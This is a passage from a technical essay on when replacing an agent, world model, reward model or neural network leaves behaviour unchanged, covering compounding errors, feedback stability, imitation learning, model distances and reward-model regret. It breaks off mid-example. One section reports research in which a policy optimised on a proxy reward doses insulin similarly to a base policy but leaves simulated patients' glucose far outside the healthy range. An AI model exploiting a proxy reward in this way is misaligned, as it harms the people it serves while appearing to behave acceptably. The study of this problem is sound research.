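| 0.99 | 0.04 | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

For small errors and short horizons the two bounds nearly agree. Nobody can improve on the second without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that attains it. The old model has two states, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it starts in. One state earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. In the new model, the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the rewarding state, and it never returns. The value of the rewarding state falls from 100 to 50.25. The 1% chance of leaving works like a second discount factor, because the agent earns each future reward only if it has not yet left.

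The loss is this large because the agent can never leave the worthless state. Suppose instead that in both models it returns to the rewarding state with a probability of 50% per step. The models still differ only by the 1% leak, but the value of the rewarding state under the new model is now 98.1. The same $\epsilon_T$ reduces the value by 1.9, compared with almost 50 before.

All these figures are for one fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that if the old model was accurate, a planner using the new one can lose up to twice the bound. Here, twice the bound is 99.5 out of 100, so even the tight version guarantees practically nothing for a planner with this horizon. Luo and colleagues report that researchers often plan with short imagined runs, of fewer than ten steps, to keep model errors from compounding. Another remedy is a model that predicts many steps at once instead of building on its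 own predictions. But many steps are harder to predict than one, so the model may be less accurate to begin with.

### When the environment pulls runs back together

Asking whether two runs are identical is too crude when situations have sizes, such as a room's temperature or a robot's position. Two rooms at 20.00 and 20.01 degrees are different states, but the difference hardly matters unless it grows. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the old and new runs at step $t$, starting from zero, and suppose

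$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + 0.01$$

At every step, the environment multiplies the existing difference by $\rho$, and the new agent's actions add another 0.01 to it. With $\rho = 0.9$, the difference settles at 0.1. After 50 steps, it reaches 0.5 with $\rho = 1$ and about 11.6 with $\rho = 1.1$, even though the agents' decisions are equally close in all three cases.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a precise form of this condition, called exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take any two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

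$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

Every difference, whether in the starting state or in an action, fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step.

For a replaced agent, the system to examine is the environment together with the old policy, including the corrections that policy makes. Suppose this combined system is stable and that, wherever the new agent goes, its action is within $\delta$ of what the old agent would have done there. The new agent then behaves like the old one with a small disturbance added to each action. The effect of each disturbance fades, and summing these effects shows that the new agent's state never differs from the old agent's by more than $C\delta/(1-\rho)$, however long the task is. This is a case of robust continuity. The condition on actions is demanding because it must hold wherever the new agent goes, so comparing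 the two agents on the old agent's recorded situations doesn't establish it.

### Small biases in insulin doses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example in which close agreement between actions was misleading. Their policies monitor glucose and give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They started from a sensible base policy and trained a new one on a reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In their plots of typical behaviour, the two policies have similar distributions of doses, with the new one rather more likely to give slightly less. But the patients' glucose levels are very different, and under the new policy they are typically far outside the healthy range.

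The likely reason is that the dosing errors are all in the same direction. In the equation above with $\rho = 1$, errors of 0.01 in random directions would typically leave a difference of about 0.07 after 50 steps, against 0.5 when every error has the same sign. A policy that has learned to save money on insulin will underdose repeatedly, yet anyone who compared only the doses would have approved this one. A replacement without such an incentive might make errors that partly cancel, so not every small change in actions should be expected to do this much harm.

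The occupancy measure does reflect the problem, because it includes the states the policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues trained further policies on the cost-saving reward while penalising distance from the base policy, measured by either action probabilities or occupancy. They scored each policy on the patients' health, in thousands of points, with scores closer to zero being better. The base policy scored −72.6, and a policy trained without a penalty scored −599. The best policy penalised on action probabilities scored −73.4, no better than the base policy, while the best one penalised on occupancy scored −47.6. A policy trained directly on the health score reached −43.4.

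In a traffic simulation, where a few automated cars influence the flow of the rest, the choice of penalty mattered much less. The base policy scored −2.28, compared with −1.29 under the best penalty on actions and −1.15 under the best penalty on occupancy. So the environment affects how well similarity of actions predicts similarity of results. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

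In the special case of a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two comparisons coincide because the answer does not influence the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as language models work over many turns and use tools, as the shop's agent already does. If the agent becomes slightly more willing to give refunds, the change may look harmless in any one reply, but it can attract customers who have no justified complaint.

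### Why similar systems can behave differently in a feedback loop

In the insulin example, behaviour in single situations gave too favourable a picture. Control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves, has two textbook cases, one where such behaviour gives too favourable a picture and one where it gives too unfavourable a picture. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for engineers, takes both from a book by Åström and Murray.

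Engineers write the simplest of the systems as $100/(s+1)$, which is shorthand for the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 100u$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output, with time in seconds. With a constant input of 1, the output climbs towards 100 over several seconds. In unit feedback, the input is the difference between a target $r$ and the current output, so $u = r - y$. The equation becomes $dy/dt = -101y + 100r$, and the output settles at 99% of the target within a few hundredths of a second.

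Another system, $100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)^2)$, is identical except that the input first passes through two smoothing stages of 0.025 seconds each. On its own, it responds to a constant input almost exactly like the simpler system, about a twentieth of a second late. In the feedback loop, that delay is several times longer than the simpler system needs to correct an error, so each correction arrives after the output has already overshot and makes the next overshoot larger. The output oscillates about seven times per second, and the oscillations double in size roughly every half second. A gain below about 84 instead of 100 would make the corrections gentle enough to keep the loop stable. A robot could become unstable in the same way if its new network issues the same commands slightly later than the old one, and replaying recorded inputs would not reveal the problem.

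The opposite case compares $100/(s+1)$ with $100/(s-1)$, which stands for $dy/dt = +y + 100u$. On its own, the second system is unstable, since any output feeds its own growth. In the feedback loop, its equation is $dy/dt = -99y + 100r$. It settles at 101% of the target, while the stable system settles at 99%, almost equally fast. The feedback is so much stronger than either system's own tendency that it barely matters whether that tendency is to grow or to decay.

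Zames and El-Sakkary (1981), in *Unstable Systems and Feedback*, introduced the gap metric, which measures how far apart the graphs of two systems lie on a scale from 0 to 1. A system's graph is the set of all input and output pairs it can produce, restricted to signals with finite energy. The metric works even for unstable systems, because the graph includes only inputs that keep the output's energy finite. Zames and El-Sakkary proved that feedback can tolerate exactly those uncertainties that are small in the gap metric. *The Gap Metric*, by El-Sakkary, shows that the changes that preserve the loop's stability and, within a small tolerance, its behaviour are also exactly those that are small in the gap metric. *Interpretations of the Gap Topology*, a survey by de Does and Schumacher, connects the gap with the weakest notion of closeness for which the loop's behaviour varies continuously.

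A close relative, the Vinnicombe or $\nu$-gap metric, is easier to calculate. *Control Theory Tutorial* describes it as a distance between systems with respect to their responses in a negative feedback loop. For systems with one input and one output it is

$$\delta_\nu = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2}}$$

where $P(i\omega)$ is the system's response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. If the pair fails a further condition, the distance is set to 1. The denominator makes a difference count for little where both responses are large, because strong feedback suppresses it there. At zero frequency, $100/(s+1)$ and $100/(s-1)$ have responses of 100 and −100. They differ by 200, but the denominator is 10,001, so the distance is only 0.02. The system with the two smoothing stages is at a distance of 0.89 from $100/(s+1)$, even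 though the two look alike outside the loop.

According to the documentation for MathWorks' *gapmetric*, which measures how far apart two systems are, a value close to zero implies that any controller that stabilises one system also stabilises the other, with similar results. How close the value must be depends on the controller's safety margin. The underlying theorems concern linear systems whose properties don't change over time, so they give no number for a neural policy or a language model. They are still a good reason to test a replacement model inside the loop, where its own actions determine what it sees next.

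### Copying an agent from its recorded runs

Developers can train a new model to copy the old agent from recordings of its runs. Imitation learning researchers call the old agent the expert, and have long studied how errors measured on the expert's runs carry over to the copy's own runs. Their findings also apply to an off-the-shelf replacement compared with the old agent only on recordings.

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a run has $H$ steps, each step earns at most 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert on an average fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in the expert's runs. The probability of at least one disagreement in a run is at most $H\epsilon$. After the first disagreement, the copy may be in unfamiliar situations and lose all the remaining reward, which is at most $H$. The expected loss is therefore at most $H^2\epsilon$.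 With 1% disagreement over 100 steps, this bound is 100, the maximum reward for the whole run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this bound is tight, up to constant factors, for problems with only three states.

Foster and colleagues get a better result by defining distance over whole runs, as the probability that the expert and the copy differ on at least one action in a run. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $R$ times this probability, however long the run is. The distance is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the copy's, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement.

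This helps when replacing an agent that chooses its actions without randomness. The shop could replay the old agent's recorded runs, ask the new model for its action at each step, and count the runs with any difference. Suppose runs have 100 steps and the models disagree on 1% of all steps. If the disagreements are spread evenly, every run may contain one, and the bound is useless. If the same number of disagreements are concentrated in one run out of 100, the new agent would behave identically in 99% of runs.

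Training can achieve a small whole-run distance. Foster and colleagues analyse copies trained with the log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions and is also the standard loss for language models. With $n$ recorded runs of an expert that doesn't randomise, and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the loss is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 1.4% of $R$, and the length of the runs doesn't appear at all. The number of candidates does depend on the length, however, if the copy has separate parameters for every step, and $R$ may grow with the length if every step earns a reward.

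The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, which a new model with a different architecture may not be able to do. An expert that acts partly at random is harder to copy, because the main part of the error then shrinks only with the square root of $n$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss relative to the total reward did not increase as the task got longer. Tests on generated text mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

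A robot's actions are continuous, so a copy that applies a force of 0.3001 where the expert applied 0.3000 has disagreed. This will happen at practically every step, which makes the whole-run distance useless, so one has to ask how the small errors propagate. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially even when the environment is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. In the problems they construct, for any copy whose actions are a smooth function of the state, with at most some fixed noise added, the error in use can be at least a constant times $1.05^H$ as large as the error that training could achieve on the expert's data. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130. The growth continues up to a limit that depends on how smooth the copy is. If the environment is unstable on its own, the factor can be $2^H$, and no method that learns only from recordings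 avoids it.

The proof uses two environments that require opposite corrections once the agent strays. The expert never strays, so its recordings look exactly the same in both. In one version, a small deviation $x$ becomes $(1.5+a)x$ at the next step in the first environment and $(-0.875+a)x$ in the second, where $a$ is the strength of the agent's correction. The deviation shrinks in the first only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if $a$ is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no single value of $a$ works in both environments.

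Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on such a problem. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in use rose. Random actions did better than the trained networks, because the environment damps random errors, whereas a network that corrects in the wrong direction keeps reinforcing its errors. The problem was designed to be difficult, and most real tasks are probably easier. Still, the result shows that good agreement on recordings and a stable environment are not enough to keep the error in use small. The environment and the new policy must be stable in combination, in which case the error in use stays within a fixed multiple of the training error.

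Two remedies follow from this analysis. The first, action chunking, is to carry out several planned actions in a row without looking at the results, which gives the environment time to damp errors before the policy reacts to them. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), this depends on the environment being stable without control. The second is to add noise to the expert's actions in some of the recorded runs, so that the recordings also include the expert's responses to deviations. This can help in smooth environments that are unstable without control.

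*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests whether small errors die out in twelve simulated tasks for robot arms, such as lifting an object or turning on a tap. Goyal disturbed one action by about the policy's usual error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew. In recorded demonstrations of the lifting task, the deviation grew fast enough to double over 24 steps in 21.1% of states, and shrank at the corresponding rate in none. No task showed clear shrinkage in more than 7% of states. Letting the policy react to the deviation often stopped the clear growth, but rarely made the deviation shrink.

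In 69.7% of states in the lifting task, the deviation grew fast enough over the first eight steps to double in that time. After that, growth mostly levelled off. A single value of $\rho$ therefore describes these tasks poorly, because errors tend to grow for a few steps and then persist. Goyal disturbed only one action per run, whereas a replacement policy differs from the original at every step. If each difference grows briefly and then persists, the differences can still add up over a long task.

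## Which differences between two world models or reward models affect behaviour?

A planner can choose the same actions under two world models that make very different predictions, or different actions under two that are almost identical. Researchers have proposed several distances meant to capture the differences that matter, each with its own conditions. Most of the resulting guarantees limit how much value an agent loses by planning with the wrong model, while fewer limit which of its actions change.

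### Comparing the predicted next states

TV is the strictest of these distances apart from KL divergence. Suppose the TV between two models' next-state probabilities is at most $\tau$ for every state and action, and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute size. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove that a policy planned with one model then loses at most

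$$\frac{4\gamma\,\tau\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

if the other model is the true one. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, this is 0.36, on a scale where values run from −10 to 10. Like the simulation lemma, the result needs no smoothness in the rewards or the dynamics, and it holds even if the agent sees the state only through a noisy sensor.

$\tau$ is rarely small when states are continuous. If one model predicts that a room will be at exactly 20.00 degrees and the other predicts 20.01, the TV is 1, the same as if the second model had predicted 90. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their example, the environment randomly moves the state up or down by a fixed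 amount. If the true amount is 1.00 and the model's is 1.01, the two predictions have no next state in common, so the KL divergence is infinite and the TV is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

A small Wasserstein distance at each step is useful only if the dynamics don't magnify it. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a model is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. Let $\Delta$ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the two models' predictions, and let the reward change by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance. For an agent with no choice of action, Asadi and colleagues show that the value differs by at most

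$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

provided that $\gamma K < 1$. Here $K$ is the smaller of the two models' constants, so only one of them has to be smooth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K_R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.47 for $K = 0.9$, 0.9 for $K = 1$ and 9 for $K = 1.1$. At $K = 1.12$ there is no bound at all. Quite ordinary environments can fail the condition. In a grid with obstacles, Asadi and colleagues find a constant of 2, since a wall can stop an agent in one square while an agent in the next square moves on. The bound then requires $\gamma$ to be below 0.5, which means an agent that hardly plans ahead.

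A bound is harder to obtain when the agent can react to the state. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar bound for a fixed policy, but its constant grows with how sharply the policy's actions change between neighbouring states. A planner that always takes the best action can change its action abruptly between such states, so the constant can be infinite.

One way around this is to compare the best achievable values directly, without following any particular policy. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, do this with a bound that they credit to earlier work. It also allows the reward to change by up to $\epsilon_R$. If the old model's optimal value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, the optimal values under the two models differ by at most

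$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma\,L\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

When $\gamma K < 1$, $L$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K)$. If the rewards are unchanged, the bound then equals the one from Asadi and colleagues, although the agent can now choose its actions.

The same $\delta$ also limits the change in every action value. The optimal action therefore cannot change in a state where the action gap exceeds $2\delta$, by the gap condition. If both models' optimal values are smooth with the same $L$, a policy that is optimal from every state under the new model loses at most $2\delta$ under the old one. With $K = 0.9$ and the other numbers as before, $2\delta$ is 0.95.

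### What happens as a wrong model approaches the true one

Kara and Yüksel ask whether the losses disappear as a wrong model gets closer and closer to the true one. The loosest notion of closeness they consider is weak convergence. It requires only that the expected value of every bounded, continuous function of the next state approaches its true value. Predictions of 20.1, 20.01 and 20.001 degrees converge weakly to 20, even though each is at a TV of 1 from it. Their results for an agent that sees the full state are in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed:

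| How the wrong models approach the true one | Does the predicted optimal cost become correct? | Does the planned policy become near-optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly, at each fixed state and action | Not always | Not always |
| Weakly, even as the state and action vary slightly, with continuous models and costs | Yes | Yes, if each policy is optimal from every starting state |
| In TV, at each fixed state and action | Not always | Not always |
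| In TV, uniformly over all states and actions | Yes | Yes, at the rate given by the bound above |

The second row also assumes bounded costs and a closed, bounded set of actions.

The third row may be surprising, given how strict TV is. In one of their examples, the error at any fixed action shrinks to zero, but every model in the sequence still underestimates the cost of some action. The planner picks that action, which has a predicted cost of 1.10 per step and a true cost of about 1.42. Planners tend to find such errors because they search for the action with the best prediction. No value is lost in this case, because nearly every other action has the same true cost.

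In the counterexample behind the condition in the second row, states are numbers from 0 to 2. In the true system, every action leads to state 1. Actions A and B have a cost of 0 in states up to 1 and $x-1$ in any higher state $x$, while action C always has a cost of 3. The wrong model predicts a next state between 0.999 and 1.001 for every state and action, so it is never off by more than 0.001. It predicts that A leads to 0.999 from any state up to 0.999.

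An agent that starts in state 0 can therefore plan to take A forever, moving to 0.999 and staying there. The wrong model predicts that it never reaches state 1, so its planned cost is zero whatever the policy prescribes there. Kara and Yüksel choose a policy that prescribes action C in state 1. But the true system puts the agent in state 1 after one step and keeps it there, so it incurs a cost of 3 at every step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted cost is 27, when it could have been zero. (Their printed formula gives 30 because it also includes a cost of 3 for the first step.) Reducing the model's error from 0.001 to a millionth doesn't lower this cost.

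The predicted optimal cost in this example is correct, because it is zero in both models. The loss comes from an action in a state that the planner did not need to consider. A planner that computes the best action for every state would avoid the loss, as would one that replans at each step, because even the wrong model predicts that A and B have zero cost in state 1.

A model can also predict the total cost badly and still lead to perfect behaviour. In another of their examples, the state jumps at random between 1 and −1, the agent's action is also 1 or −1, and the cost at each step is the squared difference between the two. The agent can match the state every time, for a total cost of 0. A wrong model predicts that the state jumps to 0.999 or −0.999, then falls to 0 and stays there, where either action has a cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this model predicts a total cost of about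 8.1. The best actions in states 1 and −1 are the same under both models, so an agent using the wrong one would still match the state every time.

Imprecise sensors can make an agent safer in this respect. If a small change in the state changes the distribution of sensor readings only slightly in TV, then under the conditions of the second row both the predicted cost and the policy converge, without requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state. For example, an agent whose sensors don't reliably distinguish state 1 from state 0.999 can't reserve its worst action for exactly 1. Kara and Yüksel also get convergence by allowing only policies whose actions vary gradually with the state.

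The sensor's noise must be smooth to guarantee that a small change in the model has only a small effect on behaviour. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which an agent estimates a hidden quantity that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sensor reports it correctly half the time and otherwise reads 0. After a reading of 0, the best estimate is 1/3. Now suppose the agent's model replaces the hidden value 0 with 0.001. Under this model, a reading of exactly 0 can only be a sensor failure, so the best estimate jumps to about 1/2. This jump raises the average squared error only slightly, from 1/6 to about 3/16.

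### Why learning from samples makes this matter

Developers usually fit world models to recorded data. A simple model might predict the next state by replaying recorded disturbances, such as gusts of wind. As recordings accumulate, their distribution converges weakly to the true one. But if the true disturbances are continuous, the total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions stays at 1 however many recordings there are, because a disturbance exactly equals one of the recorded values with probability 1 under the model and 0 in reality. Two such models fitted to separate recordings of the same system are also at a TV distance of 1 from each other, so a bound based on TV can't distinguish a harmless retraining from a serious change.

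With finitely many states and actions, weak convergence and total variation (TV) convergence are equivalent, and counting transitions is enough as long as the data keep covering every state and action. If the disturbances have a probability density, developers can fit a smooth density that converges in TV. Otherwise they must rely on smoothness in the system itself. *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology* (2025) similarly describes weak notions of closeness as generally insufficient for robustness unless the transition densities meet further regularity conditions.

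### Accurate predictions of the wrong things

All these distances weigh prediction errors only by size, but some errors are irrelevant to a planner. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers train a world model to predict well but use it to earn reward, and that better prediction doesn't necessarily bring more reward. A survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reports that a model's accuracy is often not correlated with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

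Limited capacity can cause a model to miss details that matter to the agent. In Murphy's example, a model that predicts images reduces its average error more by getting the large background right than by getting a small moving object right. If it can't do both, it may ignore the object, even if the agent has to catch it.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fitting a model to irrelevant details makes the planner choose wrongly every time. Candidate 1 has an 80% chance of success and candidate 2 has a 30% chance. Each outcome also includes ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for candidate 1 and 90% for candidate 2. The model has one adjustable rate per candidate, which covers both success and the ten irrelevant entries. The rates that make the data most probable are 0.16 for candidate 1 and 0.85 for candidate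 2. The planner treats these as chances of success and picks candidate 2, which is 50 percentage points less likely to succeed. If the model were fitted to success alone, the planner would pick candidate 1.

The size of a change in a world model's predictions can be a misleading guide to whether the agent's behaviour will change. Suppose the shop's old model predicts that 90% of customers will write back to say thank you after a refund, and the new model predicts 10%. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.8, but the plan stays the same because the shop's reward doesn't depend on thanks. Now suppose that refunding immediately earns 1 and checking the customer's identity first earns 0.9. The old model predicts no fraud, but the new one gives an immediate refund a 0.2% chance of a fraud that reduces the reward by 1,000. The TV is only 0.002, and a test on 100 cases would probably not reveal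 any difference. But the expected reward for refunding immediately falls from 1 to −1, so the agent starts checking every customer's identity.

A better comparison weights each difference in probability by the value of the next state. Zhou and colleagues do this in a tighter form of their bound. For each state and action, they calculate the expected value of the next state under both models, using the old model's optimal values each time. If $d$ is the largest difference between the two results, then $\gamma d$ replaces $\gamma L\Delta$ in the formula for $\delta$. In the shop, $d$ is 0 for the change in thanks and 2 for the change in fraud.

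If $d$ is zero and the rewards are the same, the old optimal values also satisfy the new model's Bellman equation, so both models give the same action values and the same best actions in every state. This condition is close to value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. They take a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every policy and function in these sets, the expected sum of the one-step reward and the discounted value of the next state is the same under both. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only models with identical predictions remain.

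Value equivalence is therefore a robust but narrow basis for continuity. If the shop later decides to reward thanks, two models that supported the same plan may support different ones. Something similar happens when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that a model fitted closely to what the current policy encounters is often acceptable for a single task, but that the mismatch becomes critical after such a change.

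### When a different reward model makes no difference

Replacing a reward model raises the same problem, and here mathematicians know exactly which changes are harmless in general. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best actions unchanged. So does potential shaping, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

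to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole task these additions cancel, apart from the starting term, so every action value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$.

In the shop's three-state problem, let $\Phi$ be 5 in *informed* and 0 elsewhere. Looking up the order now earns 4.5, refunding earns −4 and declining earns −5. These rewards differ greatly from the old ones, but refunding is still better than declining by exactly 1. In *open*, both actions are still worth 0.9, because $4.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 0.9$. A softmax agent also behaves as before, because the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, which cancels in its formula. Multiplying the rewards, however, would make its choices more or less random.

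The shaping terms cancel only if the planner looks ahead to the end of the task. If it stops after $h$ steps and gives the state it has reached no value, a term $\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)$ remains, and the planner will favour plans that end in states with a high $\Phi$. A shaped reward that is harmless for one planner can therefore change the behaviour of another with a shorter horizon.

The largest difference between two reward functions can thus be huge even when behaviour is identical. Gleave and colleagues proposed the EPIC distance in 2020 to correct for this. It first replaces each reward with

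$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. This removes any potential shaping. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 to 1, and scaling a reward doesn't affect it. Gleave and colleagues prove that it bounds the regret, which is the value lost by following a policy that is optimal for the other reward. The bound depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those that the policies visit.

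EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. This helps when the same reward model has to work in several environments, but it means that the EPIC distance between two reward models can be above zero even when they lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one reward model gives a reward of 1 for sending a parcel, and another gives 2 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. If half of all parcels arrive on time, the agent's action values are the same under both, but the EPIC distance is generally above zero.

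STARC distances, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, do use the transitions. One version computes, for each reward, how much better each action is than the average behaviour of a fixed reference policy, then rescales the two results to the same size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero for both potential shaping and the parcel example. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. A small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of possible values, and a large distance means that some change of policy which looks acceptable under the new reward would lose a lot of value under the old one. Neither EPIC nor STARC limits how many actions change when the distance is small but not zero, because an arbitrarily small change in reward can break a tie between actions.

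### Low average error in a reward model

A learned reward model can have a low average error on test data, which is how developers often judge it, and still lead an agent to act badly. Suppose the shop's agent has a third option in *informed*, sending a gift voucher. The true reward is 0.9 for refunding and 0 for declining or sending a voucher. A new reward model gets refunding and declining exactly right but gives vouchers a reward of 1. If vouchers make up 1% of the test data, the model's average error is only 0.01, but the agent will send a voucher to every customer and lose 0.9 each time compared with refunding.

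In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow large regret. They find similar problems when a penalty keeps the new policy near an earlier one. But they also show that for a given distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret.

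The shop example shows why both can be true. If every action makes up at least 1% of the data, the largest error is at most 100 times the average. The gap between refunding and the alternatives is 0.9, so an average error below 0.0045 rules out a switch. With a million situations and actions, at least one would make up no more than a millionth of the data, and the same guarantee would require an average error below 0.00000045, which no realistic test could establish.

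### Replacing the evaluator inside a working agent

Lee and colleagues apply several of these ideas to agents that write machine-learning programs. Such an agent writes many candidates, runs each one to see how well it does, and keeps the best. Since a run can take hours, some agents ask a language model to predict the result instead. Suppose a run has $H$ stages, the predictions at each stage are within a TV of $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ of the truth, and the evaluator that scores the final result is off by at most $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted score is then wrong by at most

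$$\min(1,\, H\epsilon_{\text{sim}}) + \epsilon_{\text{eval}}$$

With ten stages, a simulation error of 0.01 per stage and an evaluator error of 0.02, the predicted value of each candidate is off by at most 0.12. The agent therefore loses at most 0.24 by relying on the predictions, and it chooses correctly whenever the best candidate is better than the next best by more than 0.24.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the simulation with a world reward model, which predicts only which candidate would win if someone ran both. A simulated run contains no evidence beyond the task and the starting code, so the best possible direct evaluator is at least as good as any simulator with the same inputs. As they acknowledge, this argument concerns ideal evaluators, and a real one might still benefit from reasoning step by step.

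Experiments with ForeCritic favour the direct approach. This model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, against 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where both programs were new to it. The researchers then replaced the original way of choosing in three existing agents with ForeCritic, and did the same with Jev, a general-purpose decision model that is right on 56% of pairs.

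| Agent | Mean score with original method | With Jev | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 |

AIDE and ML-Master originally ran their candidate programs, so ForeCritic made them 4.4 and 7.5 times faster, while roughly preserving their scores. The similar scores are weak evidence that the agents behaved the same way, because each mean covers one run on each of ten tasks and mixes different metrics, three of which count lower scores as better. The agents could also have reached similar scores by choosing different programs.

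Two perfect evaluators can disagree if they predict different things. In an example from the same paper, one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and otherwise 0. An evaluator that predicts which program will score higher should choose the second, while one that predicts the average score should choose the first, because the second averages 0.31. Replacing one evaluator with the other would therefore change the agent's behaviour.

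### Differences that the old policy never reveals

A retailer might compute its orders with a simulator fitted to past sales, then refit the simulator as new sales come in. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies what this refitting misses. If a store orders 50 units and sells them all, the data don't show whether it would have sold 80. The refitted simulator may keep its old estimate for the larger order, so the retailer goes on ordering 50.

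As long as the market changes only slightly, the loss is at most proportional to the change per period. But if the change affects only an order size that the store never tries, neither keeping the old simulator nor refitting it to the store's own sales reveals the change, and the total loss grows with the square of time. For instance, if the larger order starts out equally profitable and improves by 0.01 each week, the total loss is about 50 after 100 weeks and about 200 after 200. The old and new simulators agree with each other and with all the recorded data, so the store keeps placing the same order when it should have switched to the larger one.

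Parikh and colleagues suggest trying other orders at random in a sample of stores for a limited time, at some cost if nothing has changed. These experiments were not always worthwhile in their simulation of a fleet of vending machines. When unsold orders cost little, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When unsold orders were expensive and a hidden change in demand affected only a few machines, refitting the simulator to ordinary sales did best. The experiments did best in most simulated scenarios once the change had reached many machines.

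## If two neural networks are close, how far apart can their actions be?

A neural network used as a policy typically outputs a number for each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest number, or turns the numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Two networks can be close in their weights (the adjustable numbers inside them) or in their outputs. A small enough difference in weights limits the difference in behaviour, but for large networks the limit is usually too loose to be useful. Outputs are easier to compare, but the most common comparison, average KL divergence, is insensitive to rare actions.

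### Different weights, identical behaviour

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units. The first unit computes ReLU$(x_1-x_2)$ and the second computes ReLU$(x_2-x_1)$. The output is 5 times the first minus 3 times the second.

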